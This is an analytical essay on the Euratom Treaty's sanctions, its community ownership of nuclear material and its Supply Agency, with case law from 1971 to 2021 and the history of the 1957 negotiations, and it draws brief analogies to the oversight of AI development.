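The administration covered only matters connected with safeguards. The managers kept their jobs, and the company remained legally responsible for what it did. Within eight days of finishing, the board had to give the Commission a report assessing its work.

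One practical task was to help set up a computerised monitoring system. The Commission told the Court that the system's results would be decisive for the board's report. ANF Lingen replied that the system mattered less than the Commission claimed, and that it was due to be working from October in any case.

ANF Lingen also argued that the Commission could have sent inspectors instead. Inspectors would have had access to the plant and its records, but they could not have rewritten the company's rules or told its staff what to do. If they had found that nobody was doing the new radiation checks, they would have had to report this to the Commission, whereas an administrator could have ordered the checks the same day.

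### Ninety-seven days to appoint an administrator

The Commission handled the case without obvious delays, but more than three months passed before the board could start work.

| Date in 1990 | Event | Days since ANF Lingen informed the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | ANF Lingen informs the Commission | 0 |
| 13 July | The Commission hears the company in Brussels | 58 |
| 1 August | The Commission decides on administration | 77 |
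| 15 August | Germany agrees to the appointment | 91 |
| 20 August | The Commission appoints the board | 96 |
| 21 August | The administration begins | 97 |
| 6 October | ANF Lingen appeals | 143 |
| 7 December | The Court orders immediate enforcement | 205 |
| 21 December | The administration ends | 219 |

Establishing the facts and hearing the company took most of the 97 days, although the parties hardly disagreed about what had happened. Finding an administrator took another 20 days, even though the government was willing to cooperate. The delay did little harm at Lingen, because the uranium was safe and the company was already tightening its controls. Such a delay would matter more if a company were about to do something dangerous. For example, a developer could start and finish a large AI training run in 97 days.

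The appeal of 6 October legally suspended the four-month sanction after 46 days. The Commission requested immediate enforcement in November, and the Court ordered it on 7 December. By then the suspension had lasted 62 days, about half of the four months, and 14 days remained.

The suspension seems to have changed little in practice. ANF Lingen told the Court of Justice that it did not oppose continuing the administration until the end of the four months, and thought an order unnecessary. In granting the Commission's request, the judges cited this and the company's own acceptance that better controls were needed.

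A hostile company could have used the same rules to escape much of the sanction. The Court ordered enforcement only until the end of the original four months, without adding the 62 days. If a company appealed on the first day and the Court took equally long, the administrator would lose half the term. The Commission could reduce the loss by applying to the Court at once. In this case it first raised the matter in its defence on 7 November, 32 days after the appeal, perhaps because the company was cooperating.

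### The questions in the 1993 judgment

The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993* (1993) dealt with whether the sanction was lawful, which the order for immediate enforcement did not settle. The issues were whether ANF Lingen had infringed the treaty, whether the Commission needs an existing infringement to impose a sanction, and whether the sanction was proportionate.

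Nobody at Lingen had meant to export uranium, which raises the question of whether a mistake can be an infringement. Article 83 applies to a breach of obligations and does not mention intent. Including mistakes is also practical, because good accounts depend on staff not forgetting things, and if only deliberate breaches counted, the Commission would have to prove what an employee was thinking whenever a record was missing. Fault can still affect the choice of sanction. The Commission assessed the seriousness of the breach from what it called an objective and a subjective point of view, and considered intent as part of the subjective assessment.

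Requiring that an infringement still exist when the Commission decides would have helped ANF Lingen a great deal, because the export was over in May and the decision came in August. But it would make one-off infringements almost impossible to punish. A company could export uranium without notice and escape any sanction by correcting its books before the Commission heard its side.

The company's position is stronger if administration is a remedy and not a punishment. In *Administrative Sanctions in EU Law*, de Moor-van Vugt distinguishes between reparatory sanctions, which put things right, and punitive ones. EU courts can allow a less strict procedure for reparatory sanctions, although she describes the difference as one of degree. The Commission defended the administration of ANF Lingen almost entirely as a way to prevent another mistake. On that reasoning, administration should end once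 the company has repaired its procedures. But the Commission also treated the seriousness of the infringement as decisive, and Article 83 ranks the sanctions by severity. Both suggest a punishment, which can be imposed even after the infringement has ended.

Proportionality depends on whether something milder would have worked. ANF Lingen could point to its clean record, its quick report to the Commission and the measures that the ministry in Lower Saxony had already ordered. In the Commission's favour, the administrators dealt only with safeguards. The full four-month term is harder to defend, since the Commission could have set a shorter one and kept the option of a further sanction if the new rules failed.

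The administration had ended two years before the judgment. A final judgment is likely to come too late for a company that wants to avoid an administrator, so the company must rely on the suspension during its appeal.

### Warnings to Dounreay, Sellafield and a Portuguese research centre

In the three known later decisions under Article 83, the Commission issued warnings and did not place any company under administration. The warnings went to the operator of Dounreay in 1992, to Sellafield in 2006 and to a Portuguese research centre in 2021.

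The uranium unaccounted for at Dounreay was mostly highly enriched, which made it much closer to weapons use than ANF Lingen's uranium. Yet the European Commission imposed a milder sanction in the Dounreay case than it had on ANF Lingen 19 months earlier.

The Commission's main reason was that the Dounreay operator had stopped the plant, so the failures could not recur during the shutdown. ANF Lingen, by contrast, was still shipping containers. The Commission also considered that the residues were hard to measure and that the Dounreay operator had found and reported the problem itself. These reasons are consistent with the ones it gave in 1990. In both cases the Commission paid more attention to the risk of repetition than to how dangerous the material was.

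The Commission may also have preferred a warning because appointing an administrator required the British government's agreement, but it did not mention this in its reasons.

The warning to Dounreay required the operator to report on its planned improvements at least two weeks before resuming normal operation, and to report within a month after resuming on how the new accounts were performing. If it failed to send the second report or to correct the failures, the Commission would consider a further sanction. A warning can therefore achieve some of what an administrator does, provided the company wants to avoid a harsher sanction.

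The Portuguese case concerned the nuclear campus of the Instituto Superior Técnico, known as CTN. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021* (2021), CTN had not sent a correct and complete description of its installation in time. It had also failed to keep accounts that could produce a complete inventory of its nuclear material. CTN had three months to report on its corrections.

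CTN's failure seems more basic than ANF Lingen's, since a centre without a reliable inventory cannot say what material it has. But the Commission published only a summary of the CTN decision, without the quantities involved or its reasons for choosing a warning, so outsiders cannot study its reasoning in detail as they can for the 1990 and 1992 cases.

The power has hardly changed since 1990. Article 83 contains the same four sanctions and the same requirement of common accord, and an appeal still suspends a sanction. *Neuere Entwicklungen des Euratom-Rechts* (Grunwald 2010), a review of developments in Euratom law, finds that even the Treaty of Lisbon left the Euratom Treaty's central provisions unchanged. Grunwald had represented the Commission against ANF Lingen and knew the sanctions well.

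### Administrators, trustees and owners

Placing a company under administration does not expropriate its owners. ANF Lingen's American parent kept its shares, and the board had no authority to sell the company or its assets. When the four months ended, the managers no longer had to follow the board's instructions, but they still had to obey the safeguards rules.

A fine gives a company a financial reason to comply but leaves its managers to decide what to change. An administrator can make that decision for them, which is useful if the company is willing to obey but badly organised, as ANF Lingen seems to have been. A large fine may be better at deterring a company that breaks the rules on purpose for profit, because four months of supervision might cost it much less than it gained.

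EU merger control also uses outsiders to supervise companies, but gives them less power. If a company promises the Commission to sell a factory in return for permission to merge, for example, a monitoring trustee may check whether it keeps the promise. The company pays the trustee, subject to the Commission's approval. The trustee's main job is to report to the Commission, whereas ANF Lingen's administrators could give orders. The company also offers the promises itself, while the Commission can impose administration under Euratom against a company's will.

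Banking law has a closer equivalent. In 2019 the European Central Bank, which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, appointed temporary administrators to replace the board of the Italian bank Banca Carige and run the whole bank, after most of the board had resigned. The EU's 2014 directive on failing banks allows such administrators either to replace the management or to work alongside it, normally for up to a year. The supervisor appoints them without needing the government to agree to its choice.

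Bank administration is therefore broader and longer than the administration the Commission imposed at Lingen. It is also an example of European law outside Euratom letting a common institution put someone in charge of a private company. A bank's administrators need authority over its loans, spending and staff because they are trying to restore its finances or management, while Euratom's administrators need authority over whatever affects the control of nuclear material.

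### How strong the power is

The ANF Lingen case can make this power look formidable. The Commission sent a board of three outsiders into a private company for the longest term allowed, over a mistake that had harmed nobody and that the company itself had reported. The regional ministry had already intervened, but the company's managers still had to accept the board's instructions on safeguards.

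In effect, the Commission had imposed a supervised compliance programme. The administrators' job was only to review procedures, help with a monitoring system and make sure staff followed the rules. The company kept its managers, its uranium and its business. It wanted to prevent another mistake as much as the Commission did, and the German government agreed to the board.

The Commission itself chose some of the limits of that programme. Article 83 provides for placing "the undertaking" under administration and does not restrict this to one department or subject. But Article 84 confines all safeguards powers to the objectives of the safeguards chapter. An administrator could probably stop every shipment from a plant until its accounts were reliable, even at great expense to the company, but could not change the company's prices or replace its suppliers merely because that seemed good for the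 business.

The case is less informative about a company that resists. If ANF Lingen's managers had refused to follow instructions, the board could not have forced them to comply, and the Commission would have depended on German authorities to enforce the sanction. If Germany had sided with the company, the board might never have been appointed.

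## Ownership of nuclear material and control of its supply

Besides regulating companies' conduct through inspections and sanctions, the Euratom Treaty gives the Community rights over the nuclear material itself. The Community owns the plutonium and enriched uranium in civil plants, and the Euratom Supply Agency has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for nuclear material. Both powers have been weaker in practice than they appear in the treaty.

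### What the Community owns

Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* makes special fissile materials the property of the Community. This applies to any such material that a state or company produces or imports, provided it is subject to safeguards, so the Community does not own material exempt from safeguards for defence reasons. Natural uranium is not a special fissile material, and its ownership depends on national law. When a French plant enriches natural uranium for a French utility, the Community becomes the owner of the enriched product.

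Article 87 gives the holder of the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to the treaty's rules on safeguards, supply and health. A utility can therefore burn the Community's uranium in its reactor without the Community's permission.

The holder also has the financial benefits and risks of an owner. Under Articles 88 and 89, the Supply Agency keeps an account of the materials' value. If a utility imports enriched uranium worth €10 million, the Agency credits the utility with €10 million because the Community has acquired the uranium, and debits it the same amount because the Community leaves the uranium in its possession. The entries cancel out, so nobody pays anything. The utility bears the loss if the uranium's value later falls to €8 million, and keeps the gain if it rises.

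The Community keeps some control over where the material goes. Producers can export special fissile materials only through the Agency, and the Commission must authorise the export.

Under Article 80, the Commission can require companies to deposit surplus special fissile materials with the Agency or in stores that the Commission can supervise. The power covers material that companies have recovered or obtained as a by-product and are neither using nor ready to use, such as plutonium that a reprocessing plant has separated but nobody needs yet. The Commission appears never to have used this power. It would do little to keep plutonium away from a company, because a depositor who asks for the material back must receive it "forthwith".

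### Who owns the uranium in a bankruptcy

If a European utility went bankrupt with enriched uranium in store, the liquidator could not sell the uranium itself, because the Community owns it. The treaty has no special rule for this case, but the liquidator could presumably sell the right to use the uranium to another utility, with the Agency's involvement, and the creditors would receive roughly what the uranium was worth. Community ownership would affect who could take over the uranium more than who got the money.

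The bankruptcy of the uranium trader Nuexco tested whether Community ownership could decide a dispute between companies. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the European enrichment company Urenco delivered enriched uranium to the Brazilian state firm Industrias Nucleares do Brasil (INB) in 1984. INB paid Siemens to store it in Germany, first at Hanau and later at Lingen. In 1993 INB arranged to lease some of it out through Nuexco's Swiss company. The user would become the owner, pay INB a royalty and later return a similar batch.

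Nuexco's American company went bankrupt in 1995, and its Swiss company then faced bankruptcy proceedings too. INB, the Swiss bank UBS and an American utility, Texas Utilities, all claimed the uranium. INB argued that because the uranium had been enriched in the Community, the deal had not transferred ownership to anyone. A German court rejected INB's claim, and the appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 86 could make such a transfer void.

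The Court answered in 2006 mainly by interpreting Article 75, which exempts some processing contracts from the supply chapter. The rules on Community ownership also do not apply when a foreign customer has material processed in the Community and the material then leaves. Times Higher Education's *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (2006) reproduces the ruling. The judges held that enrichment is a form of processing, and that the customer may get back different uranium of corresponding quality and quantity. A foreign company also does not become a Euratom undertaking just by buying, selling or storing enriched uranium in the Community.

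This undermined INB's attempt to use Community ownership to undo the deal, though the German court still had to decide who owned the uranium. The Commission had intervened to argue that all enrichment contracts should go through the Agency, but after the ruling foreign producers only had to notify it of theirs, according to Agence Europe's *Uranium enrichment contracts between EU companies and third countries not covered* (2006).

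Article 75 still applies safeguards to such material while it is in a member state. Inspectors could therefore check foreign uranium at Lingen even if the Community did not own it and the Agency had not signed the contract.

### How the Supply Agency was meant to work

The supply chapter, Articles 52 to 76, is based on equal access, meaning that no user should be able to secure a privileged position. The Euratom Supply Agency has its own legal personality and finances, but the Commission appoints its head, gives it directions and can veto its decisions.

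The Agency's two main rights are a right of option and an exclusive right to conclude supply contracts. The right of option lets it buy ores and source materials produced in the Community before anyone else, and acquire the right to use special fissile materials, which the Community already owns. Producers must normally offer their output to the Agency before they use, transfer or store it. The exclusive right covers contracts for material from inside and outside the Community.

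Article 60 describes a centrally organised market:

1. Users tell the Agency what material they need, for what use, when and at what price. Producers tell it what they can offer.
2. The Agency informs users of the offers and the total demand, and sets a deadline for orders.
3. Once it has the orders, the Agency announces the terms on which it can meet them.
4. If there is too little material, the Agency shares it out in proportion to the orders. If users order 1,000 tonnes from an offer of 800, each receives 80% of its order.

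The Agency must meet every order unless there is a legal or material obstacle. It can choose the country that imported material comes from, but only if the user gets terms at least as favourable as those in the order. If the Agency cannot deliver within a reasonable time, or can do so only at excessive prices, Article 66 entitles users to buy directly from abroad for a year, and the Commission can extend this period.

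### Why companies negotiate and the Agency signs

This system was designed for scarcity. Brush, a lawyer at the US Atomic Energy Commission, explains in *Permanence of Powers* (1973) that uranium supply proved far larger than the treaty's drafters had expected, so users gained permission to deal with each other directly. He adds that American law in 1958 gave the government title to enriched uranium and plutonium but let private companies conclude supply contracts among themselves, which shows that a government can own a material without controlling every contract for it.

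The Agency introduced a simplified procedure for natural uranium and thorium in May 1960, shortly before it began work. According to the Commission's account in the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971), a user negotiated with a supplier of its choice, within general conditions set by the Agency, and submitted the contract to the Agency. If the Agency did not object within eight days, the law treated it as having concluded the contract. A contract that bypassed the Agency was void. Under later rules, the Agency had ten working days to sign or refuse.

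The Agency had little choice of supplier for enriched uranium because the United States had a near-monopoly. It collected demand forecasts and took part in negotiations between the American authorities and the European users, but it could not balance competing offers against orders.

### France ignores the Agency

France argued that the supply chapter had expired. Article 76 allowed the Council to confirm the chapter seven years after the treaty entered into force, and otherwise required new provisions. The seven years ended on 31 December 1964. The Commission had proposed amendments that November, but the Council neither adopted them nor confirmed the chapter.

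According to *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Roemer* (Roemer, 1971), the independent legal opinion that preceded the judgment, the French government told French companies in November 1965 that the chapter no longer applied. The French Atomic Energy Commission then made contracts without the Agency. It imported 3,555 kg of slightly enriched uranium from Germany, 116 kg of plutonium from Italy and further plutonium from Canada, and agreed to supply about 2,000 kg of enriched uranium to Italy.

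When the Commission took France to court, France defended itself on practical as well as legal grounds. It argued that the Agency had never organised a joint purchase of natural uranium or used its power to reject a contract, so its role was a formality. It also argued that other member states had suffered no harm. The Commission replied that the Agency strengthened the position of European buyers in a market with few sellers, and that its work on American supplies had secured good terms.

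The European Court of Justice ruled against France in December 1971. It held that the states had transferred real powers to a Community of unlimited duration and could take them back only under an express provision of the treaty. The supply chapter would stay in force until the Council replaced it. The court accepted that the Agency had not balanced supply and demand for enriched uranium and plutonium, but held that market conditions could not make the rules optional.

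The ruling secured the Agency's legal rights but did not make it more active. It came six years after France had told its companies to disregard those rights. The Commission said it had waited because it expected the Council to settle the matter, and because France's first open refusal to comply, when it would not send annual reports on its mining, had little practical importance.

### Unsold Portuguese uranium

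Empresa Nacional de Urânio (ENU), a Portuguese mining company, wanted the Agency to do more. Portugal had no nuclear power stations, so ENU had to export everything it produced. The French utility EDF had bought about 73% of this under a long-term contract but then declined to sign another, and prices for immediate sale were too low to cover ENU's costs.

The European Court of Justice's *Empresa Nacional de Urânio SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1993) recounts how ENU asked the Agency in October 1987 to use its right of option on 350 tonnes of uranium concentrate. The Agency replied in 1988 that the problem was serious. In December 1989 the Commission called for a "special course of action". The Agency tried to persuade European utilities to take the uranium, but none responded. ENU formally referred the matter to the Commission in December 1990 and sued when it still had no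 answer.

The judges treated the Agency's years of inaction as an implied refusal. Anyone affected by the Agency's use of its rights can refer the matter to the Commission, which must decide within a month, and the Commission had not done so. More than five years after its first request, ENU won a ruling that it was entitled to a decision. The ruling did not require the Agency to buy the uranium. ENU went back to court over the refusal itself and lost, at first instance in 1995 and on appeal in 1997.

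The Agency may therefore choose not to use its right of option. It also could not easily have made utilities buy from ENU by choosing the origin of their imports, because it would have had to meet the terms in their orders and the market price was below ENU's costs.

### Refusing Russian uranium in 1994

The Agency acted much more firmly when it only had to refuse. In November 1993 a German utility, Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems (KLE), submitted a contract to buy 400 tonnes of natural uranium from British Nuclear Fuels. The price was low and the contract did not name the uranium's country of origin. When the Agency asked, the seller said the uranium would come from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and probably from Russia.

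On 6 January 1994 the Agency signed the contract on condition that none of the uranium came from those countries. The signature legally approved the contract, but the condition prevented KLE from receiving the uranium it had agreed to buy.

KLE argued that the Agency, like a notary, had to sign any contract that met the formal requirements and had no authority to pursue a policy of diversifying suppliers. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994) rejected this because the simplified procedure had not taken away the Agency's exclusive right to conclude contracts. The Agency could still decide whether, with whom and on what terms to conclude them. It was trying to keep the former Soviet republics' share of supplies at about 20–25%. In the Commission's view, letting KLE exceed that share would have privileged it over other users, which was a legal obstacle to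 meeting its order. The Community also had an agreement with the Soviet Union that goods should trade at market-related prices.

KLE had a fair complaint about predictability. It said the Agency had never told it of any quota. The Commission answered that there were no fixed quotas and that the Agency assessed each case within a policy known to the industry. This gave the Agency flexibility, but a utility could not work out beforehand exactly how much cheap Russian uranium it would be allowed to buy. KLE sued for annulment and damages in *Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems v Commission*, but lost in February 1997 and lost its appeal in April 1999.

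### Dependence on Russian fuel in 2025 and 2026

The power to refuse contracts became important again after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Bulgaria, Czechia, Finland, Hungary and Slovakia operate Soviet-designed reactors, whose fuel has come mainly from Russia. In its May 2025 plan to end Russian energy imports, the Commission announced restrictions on new contracts for Russian nuclear material that need the Agency's signature, and a separate trade measure on Russian enriched uranium. The EU's January 2026 law to phase out Russian gas did not cover nuclear fuel.

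The Lippe-Ems case gives the Agency a good legal basis for refusing new contracts because of where the material comes from. But refusing them would take time to end the dependence, because contracts already in force would continue, and the treaty normally allows contracts to run for up to ten years.

Article 75 also leaves a gap, because a European utility could send its own natural uranium to Russia for enrichment and take enriched uranium back. It would only have to notify the Agency, since the 2006 ruling counts enrichment as processing. The Commission could stop the arrangement if the work would be inefficient or unsafe or would lose material to the Community's detriment, but the article does not list dependence on a hostile supplier as a ground. This is a reason to use a trade measure as well as the requirement that the Agency sign supply contracts.

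### Controlling supply and checking use

Supply controls determine who may receive nuclear material and from whom, while safeguards inspectors check what recipients do with it. The Agency cannot replace inspection by choosing among customers, because Article 52 forbids it to discriminate between them according to intended use, unless that use is unlawful or breaks a foreign supplier's conditions.

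In the French case, the Commission argued that supply, safeguards and ownership belonged together, while France said that safeguards could work without the supply chapter. The history mostly supports France. Inspectors went on checking material while companies negotiated their own contracts, and Roemer reports that the Commission learned from inspection reports about the contracts France had made without the Agency.

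Euratom has been much better at checking how nuclear material is used than at controlling its supply. An authority that allocated AI chips to companies would still need inspectors to find out what those companies trained.

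## Why six governments accepted these powers in 1957

The six founding governments signed the Euratom Treaty less than two years after their foreign ministers first discussed it. France hoped for help with an expensive nuclear programme, while West Germany cared more about a general common market. Neither accepted the plan as first proposed. France kept inspectors out of its weapons programme, and West Germany obtained unlimited use of the nuclear material that its companies would no longer own.

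### From Messina to the American agreement

The talks began soon after August 1954, when the French parliament rejected the European Defence Community, a plan for a common army of the same six countries. Jean Monnet, the French official who headed the European Coal and Steel Community, then looked for a field where integration would meet less resistance, and by February 1955 he favoured atomic energy.

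The foreign ministers met at Messina in Sicily in early June 1955 and decided to study both atomic energy and a common market. A committee under Paul-Henri Spaak, Belgium's foreign minister, carried out the study. Britain took part but withdrew in November.

The Intergovernmental Committee's *Report of the Heads of Delegation to the Foreign Ministers*, usually called the Spaak Report, appeared on 21 April 1956. It dealt with the common market, Euratom and a few other urgent fields, and it did not bind the governments, according to a summary by the Luxembourg history centre CVCE. The foreign ministers met in Venice at the end of May and accepted it as the basis for two treaties. The conference to draft them was due to open in Brussels on 26 June, according to the ECSC High Authority's *The Brussels Report* (1956).

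By October 1956 the negotiators were stuck. After a ministers' meeting in Paris on 20 and 21 October, the French foreign ministry reviewed the German position on every point (Ministère des Affaires étrangères français, 1956). Two weeks later the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, and the German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, met in Paris and agreed on most of the disputed points. They met at the height of the Suez crisis, in which Europe's oil supply was at risk and the United States forced France and Britain to abandon their invasion of Egypt.

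The heads of government resolved the remaining disputes in February 1957, and the six states signed both treaties on 25 March. The French and German parliaments ratified them in July. In 1958 Euratom and the United States agreed on a joint programme to build American-type reactors in Europe, with a total capacity of about one million kilowatts by 1963.

### American uranium and American conditions

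In the mid-1950s only the United States could sell enriched uranium in large quantities. Its enrichment plants used about 12% of American electricity in 1956, according to Skogmar's *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957* (1999), which relies mainly on American diplomatic papers. France wanted a European enrichment plant, but American officials refused to share the technology. Instead, in February 1956 President Eisenhower offered 20,000 kg of uranium-235 for civil use abroad.

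The United States wanted controls in return for its cooperation. Just before the Venice conference, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles sent the US embassies in the six capitals a statement of American views on Euratom. Most of it expressed preferences, but Dulles made substantial cooperation conditional on Euratom having authority over nuclear fuel "as complete as if Euratom owned fuel". He also objected to letting member states buy fuel elsewhere.

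Before Euratom, the United States relied on separate agreements that let its own inspectors check whether a country used American material peacefully. Dulles, who was particularly worried about plutonium, thought that one large safeguards organisation would work better than separate controls in many countries. Monnet told American officials in April 1956 that Euratom should do the inspecting itself. The United States accepted this in the 1958 agreement, despite the objection that the Europeans would be inspecting themselves. Skogmar calls it the only time the Americans made this concession for nuclear resources they exported.

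European documents also link foreign help to controls. In November 1956 the six governments asked three experts, later known as the Three Wise Men, how much nuclear energy their countries could soon produce. Their report, *A Target for Euratom* (Armand, Etzel and Giordani, 1957), attributed the offers of help they had received in the United States, Britain and Canada partly to "the Euratom provisions for an effective system of control of fissile materials". Canada would sell natural uranium only with a guarantee of peaceful use.

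The Wise Men's report is dated 4 May 1957, after the six governments had signed the Euratom treaty but before their parliaments had voted on it, and it was partly an argument for ratification. Louis Armand, its French author, had directed the first draft of the atomic energy plan. But the three men had held their talks in Washington in early February, when the governments were still negotiating the treaty's last clauses.

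The six could have obtained some American uranium without Euratom, although the United States promised a community much larger resources on more generous terms. In June 1956 it concluded separate agreements with France and West Germany, among others. Britain was another possible supplier, and the reactors that Britain and France were building ran on natural rather than enriched uranium.

Dulles also did not get everything he asked for. The final treaty let users buy outside the Supply Agency in some circumstances. When Spaak asked in February 1957 whether the draft would cause problems for the United States, Dulles said it would "certainly be happier" with common ownership, but he did not make this a condition.

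Historians disagree about how large a part the United States played in creating Euratom. In *The Peaceful Atom as Political Weapon*, John Krige argues that the State Department used America's nuclear dominance to divert French and German resources into a civil programme under Euratom. Skogmar also treats the United States as one of the main actors, but finds no high-level American effort to promote a six-country nuclear organisation before the Messina conference. He reports three views of the idea's origin. Peter Weilemann attributes it to an American diplomat in Paris who inspired Monnet's circle, and Peter Fischer attributes it to Armand. Pierre Guillen holds that it did not come from the French government.

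These accounts are easier to reconcile for 1956 than for 1955. Whoever had the idea, the Americans presented their conditions to the governments before anyone began drafting the treaty. *Between Pax Americana and an Pact Atomica*, an article on American–German relations during the talks, describes the American influence on West Germany's position as "indirect, yet crucial".

Some American offers probably made little difference. The United States controlled most of the uranium from the Belgian Congo under an agreement with Belgium. In July 1956 it agreed that Euratom could take over Belgium's rights and duties under the agreement. Skogmar doubts that this persuaded anyone, because governments had begun to realise that uranium would not stay scarce.

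### A check on West Germany

After the war, the occupying powers barred West Germany from any significant nuclear activity. The Paris Agreements of October 1954 lifted this ban, so West Germany could build a civil nuclear industry. Its neighbours had only a qualified promise that it would not build atomic weapons as well. Adenauer promised not to manufacture them on West German territory, but the promise did not cover production abroad. He also referred to a legal doctrine under which a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from its obligations.

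In November 1955 a British government committee thought that nuclear cooperation mattered so much to most European countries mainly because they wanted to keep some military control over Germany. A Council of Europe report of October 1956 described the control of peaceful nuclear materials as essentially a matter of military security, because plutonium and highly enriched uranium can be used directly in weapons.

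The worry had some basis. Franz Josef Strauss, West Germany's minister for atomic energy, opposed Euratom and preferred direct cooperation with Britain and the United States. He defended free markets in public, but according to Skogmar, he admitted in private that he largely wanted to keep open the option of German nuclear weapons.

Dulles was thinking of Germany too, but he mainly feared that it might leave the Western alliance in return for reunification. The first aim in his May 1956 statement was to revive European integration and so tie Germany "organically to the West". *The nuclear nation and the German question* finds that the Americans also tried to keep tight control over West Germany's nuclear sector through their own agreement with Bonn.

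Skogmar concludes that Euratom eventually became mainly a way to keep West Germany free of nuclear weapons, a role it held until West Germany joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This explains why others wanted inspections, but Adenauer had other reasons to agree to them. He had supported nuclear cooperation with France since April 1955, before consulting German scientists or industry, because he considered it crucial to Franco-German relations. In early 1956 he overruled reluctant ministers and warned them that foreign pressure, especially from the United States, was growing. Germany was also about ten years behind in nuclear technology and needed partners to catch up.

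Some supporters of strict controls wanted them to apply beyond Germany. In January 1956 Monnet's Action Committee, a group of party and trade union leaders from the six countries, called for an exclusively peaceful Euratom. Its plan would have prevented France as well as Germany from having nuclear weapons under national control. The German Social Democrats supported the same model.

Relying on American papers may also make the German problem look larger than it was for the Europeans. Dulles's telegrams are good evidence of his own aims but weaker evidence of Italy's or Luxembourg's. Skogmar assigns Italy and the Benelux countries secondary roles in the negotiations.

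### Fear of an energy shortage

By 1957 the six countries imported nearly a quarter of their energy, equivalent to about 100 million tonnes of coal a year. Most of this was oil from the Middle East. Armand and colleagues expected imports to double within ten years and reach a third of total demand. They expected the yearly bill to rise from $2 billion to $4 billion.

The 1957 report "A Target for Euratom" proposed building 15 million kilowatts of nuclear capacity by the end of 1967. This would keep energy imports at about 165 million tonnes of coal equivalent, the level expected for 1963. The governments' separate plans came to only about 6 million kilowatts.

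The economic case was weaker than the target suggests. The three men estimated that nuclear electricity would cost 11 to 14 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour, compared with 11 to 12 mills from new plants burning imported fuel. Nuclear plants would also require nearly $4 billion more investment. The case therefore depended on falling nuclear costs and on the danger of another interruption in oil supplies, a danger the three men said they could not put a price on.

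The Suez crisis made that danger vivid at a good time for the negotiators. CVCE's *The failure of Euratom* describes the aim of the nuclear programme as stopping other countries from using oil to put pressure on Europe. Suez can help explain why the governments finished the treaty quickly, but it cannot explain where the controls came from. The Messina conference took place more than a year before the crisis, and the Spaak Report had already set out a common system of supply and safeguards in April 1956.

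Fear of an oil shortage made controls more acceptable, although energy needs do not by themselves require inspectors. The quickest way to build reactors was to buy foreign designs and fuel, and foreign suppliers wanted to know what happened to their material.

The forecasts soon proved wrong. Armand, who became the first president of Euratom's Commission, conceded in 1958 that the six would probably miss the target. The joint programme with the United States also went badly. The safeguards continued to work even though the energy programme that had helped to justify them failed.

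### A small industry with few owners

Outside France, European companies had almost no nuclear experience in 1957. France's Atomic Energy Commission, the CEA, was a state body, and its programme was only about a tenth the size of Britain's. Monnet thought a nuclear community had a good chance because the field had no vested interests. A government could hand over powers without taking a profitable business away from anyone.

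German companies had no reactors, but they strongly opposed Euratom. They and the economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, regarded it as a French attempt to impose state planning on German industry. They wanted to work with American and British firms, whose technology was better. The description of a state-run industry fits France much better than Germany, where industry was private.

This resistance influenced which powers Euratom received. Mathijsen, a former legal adviser to Euratom, explains in *Problems Connected with the Creation of Euratom* that the Community got very little authority over investment because the member states believed in free enterprise, "officially at least". Companies had to tell the Commission about their investment projects, but it could only give an opinion. Mathijsen adds that these opinions could still matter to banks.

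The states were more willing to limit owners' rights where they saw a strong public interest. The treaty allows the Community to obtain licences to use nuclear patents even if the inventor objects, with compensation and a right of appeal. Mathijsen counts this among the most extensive powers in the treaty and compares it to expropriation.

The nuclear industry's small size reduced the number of opponents, but it was probably not essential to the governments' acceptance. In 1951 the same six governments had given a common authority direct powers over coal and steel companies, which were large, old and often private.

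### The bargain with the Common Market

France wanted Euratom and feared that French industry could not withstand a customs union. Germany and the Benelux countries wanted the Common Market, which German industry was strong enough to benefit from. Each side could therefore offer the other something it wanted.

At first France refused to link Euratom to the Common Market. The United States also opposed a link, because Dulles feared that a dispute over the Common Market would make Euratom fail too. But Strauss thought Germany would never get the Common Market unless France took a real step towards it at the same time as Euratom. The Venice conference established a link in principle, and in November 1956 Mollet promised to work to complete both treaties together.

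At the same meeting, Adenauer accepted the principle of harmonising social costs in the Common Market, which France had demanded. On Euratom, he accepted a purchase monopoly in principle, weaker inspection of French military activities, and research that would let France test a weapon in four years. In return, Mollet accepted the link between the treaties and exceptions to the purchase monopoly.

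Deschamps, in *Euratom and France's military plans*, also argues that Adenauer made his final concession on military inspections because he was determined to get the Common Market. Skogmar goes further and concludes that agreement on Euratom was probably a precondition for the Common Market treaty.

Adenauer and the French parliament both supported some form of Euratom before it was firmly linked to the Common Market. Adenauer agreed to nuclear cooperation in April 1955. French deputies voted for Euratom by 332 to 181 in July 1956, when they still expected the Common Market to take much longer. The link therefore explains Germany's acceptance of unequal terms better than it explains the existence of Euratom.

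### The Coal and Steel Community as a precedent

The governments already had an example of supranational control of companies. The 1951 treaty had created a High Authority that could demand information from coal and steel producers, impose a levy on them and fine them. The High Authority had been working for almost three years when the Euratom talks began.

People from the Coal and Steel Community also promoted Euratom. In December 1954 its parliamentary assembly called for the Community's powers to be extended to other forms of energy, including atomic energy. Monnet led the High Authority until 1955, and his Action Committee asked for a nuclear organisation on the same model. Dulles told Eisenhower in January 1956 that the Coal and Steel Community was a proven and successful institution.

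The precedent did not overcome every objection. The European Defence Community, another supranational project for the same six countries, failed in France despite strong American pressure. Many French deputies, though used to a European authority for steel, would not accept one for the army. Influential people in France also thought the intricate defence treaty ruled out French nuclear weapons.

The Coal and Steel Community gave negotiators a working example and experienced officials, but the governments still had to decide how much of that model they wanted in a field so close to defence. The drafters left out the High Authority's power to fine companies.

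### France's freedom to make weapons

When the negotiations began, France was preparing to build a bomb but had not yet decided to do so. The government allowed secret studies at the end of 1954 and secret funding in May 1955. Deschamps describes how the CEA's managers came to see Euratom as a way to share civil costs with the other five countries and free up French money for the military programme.

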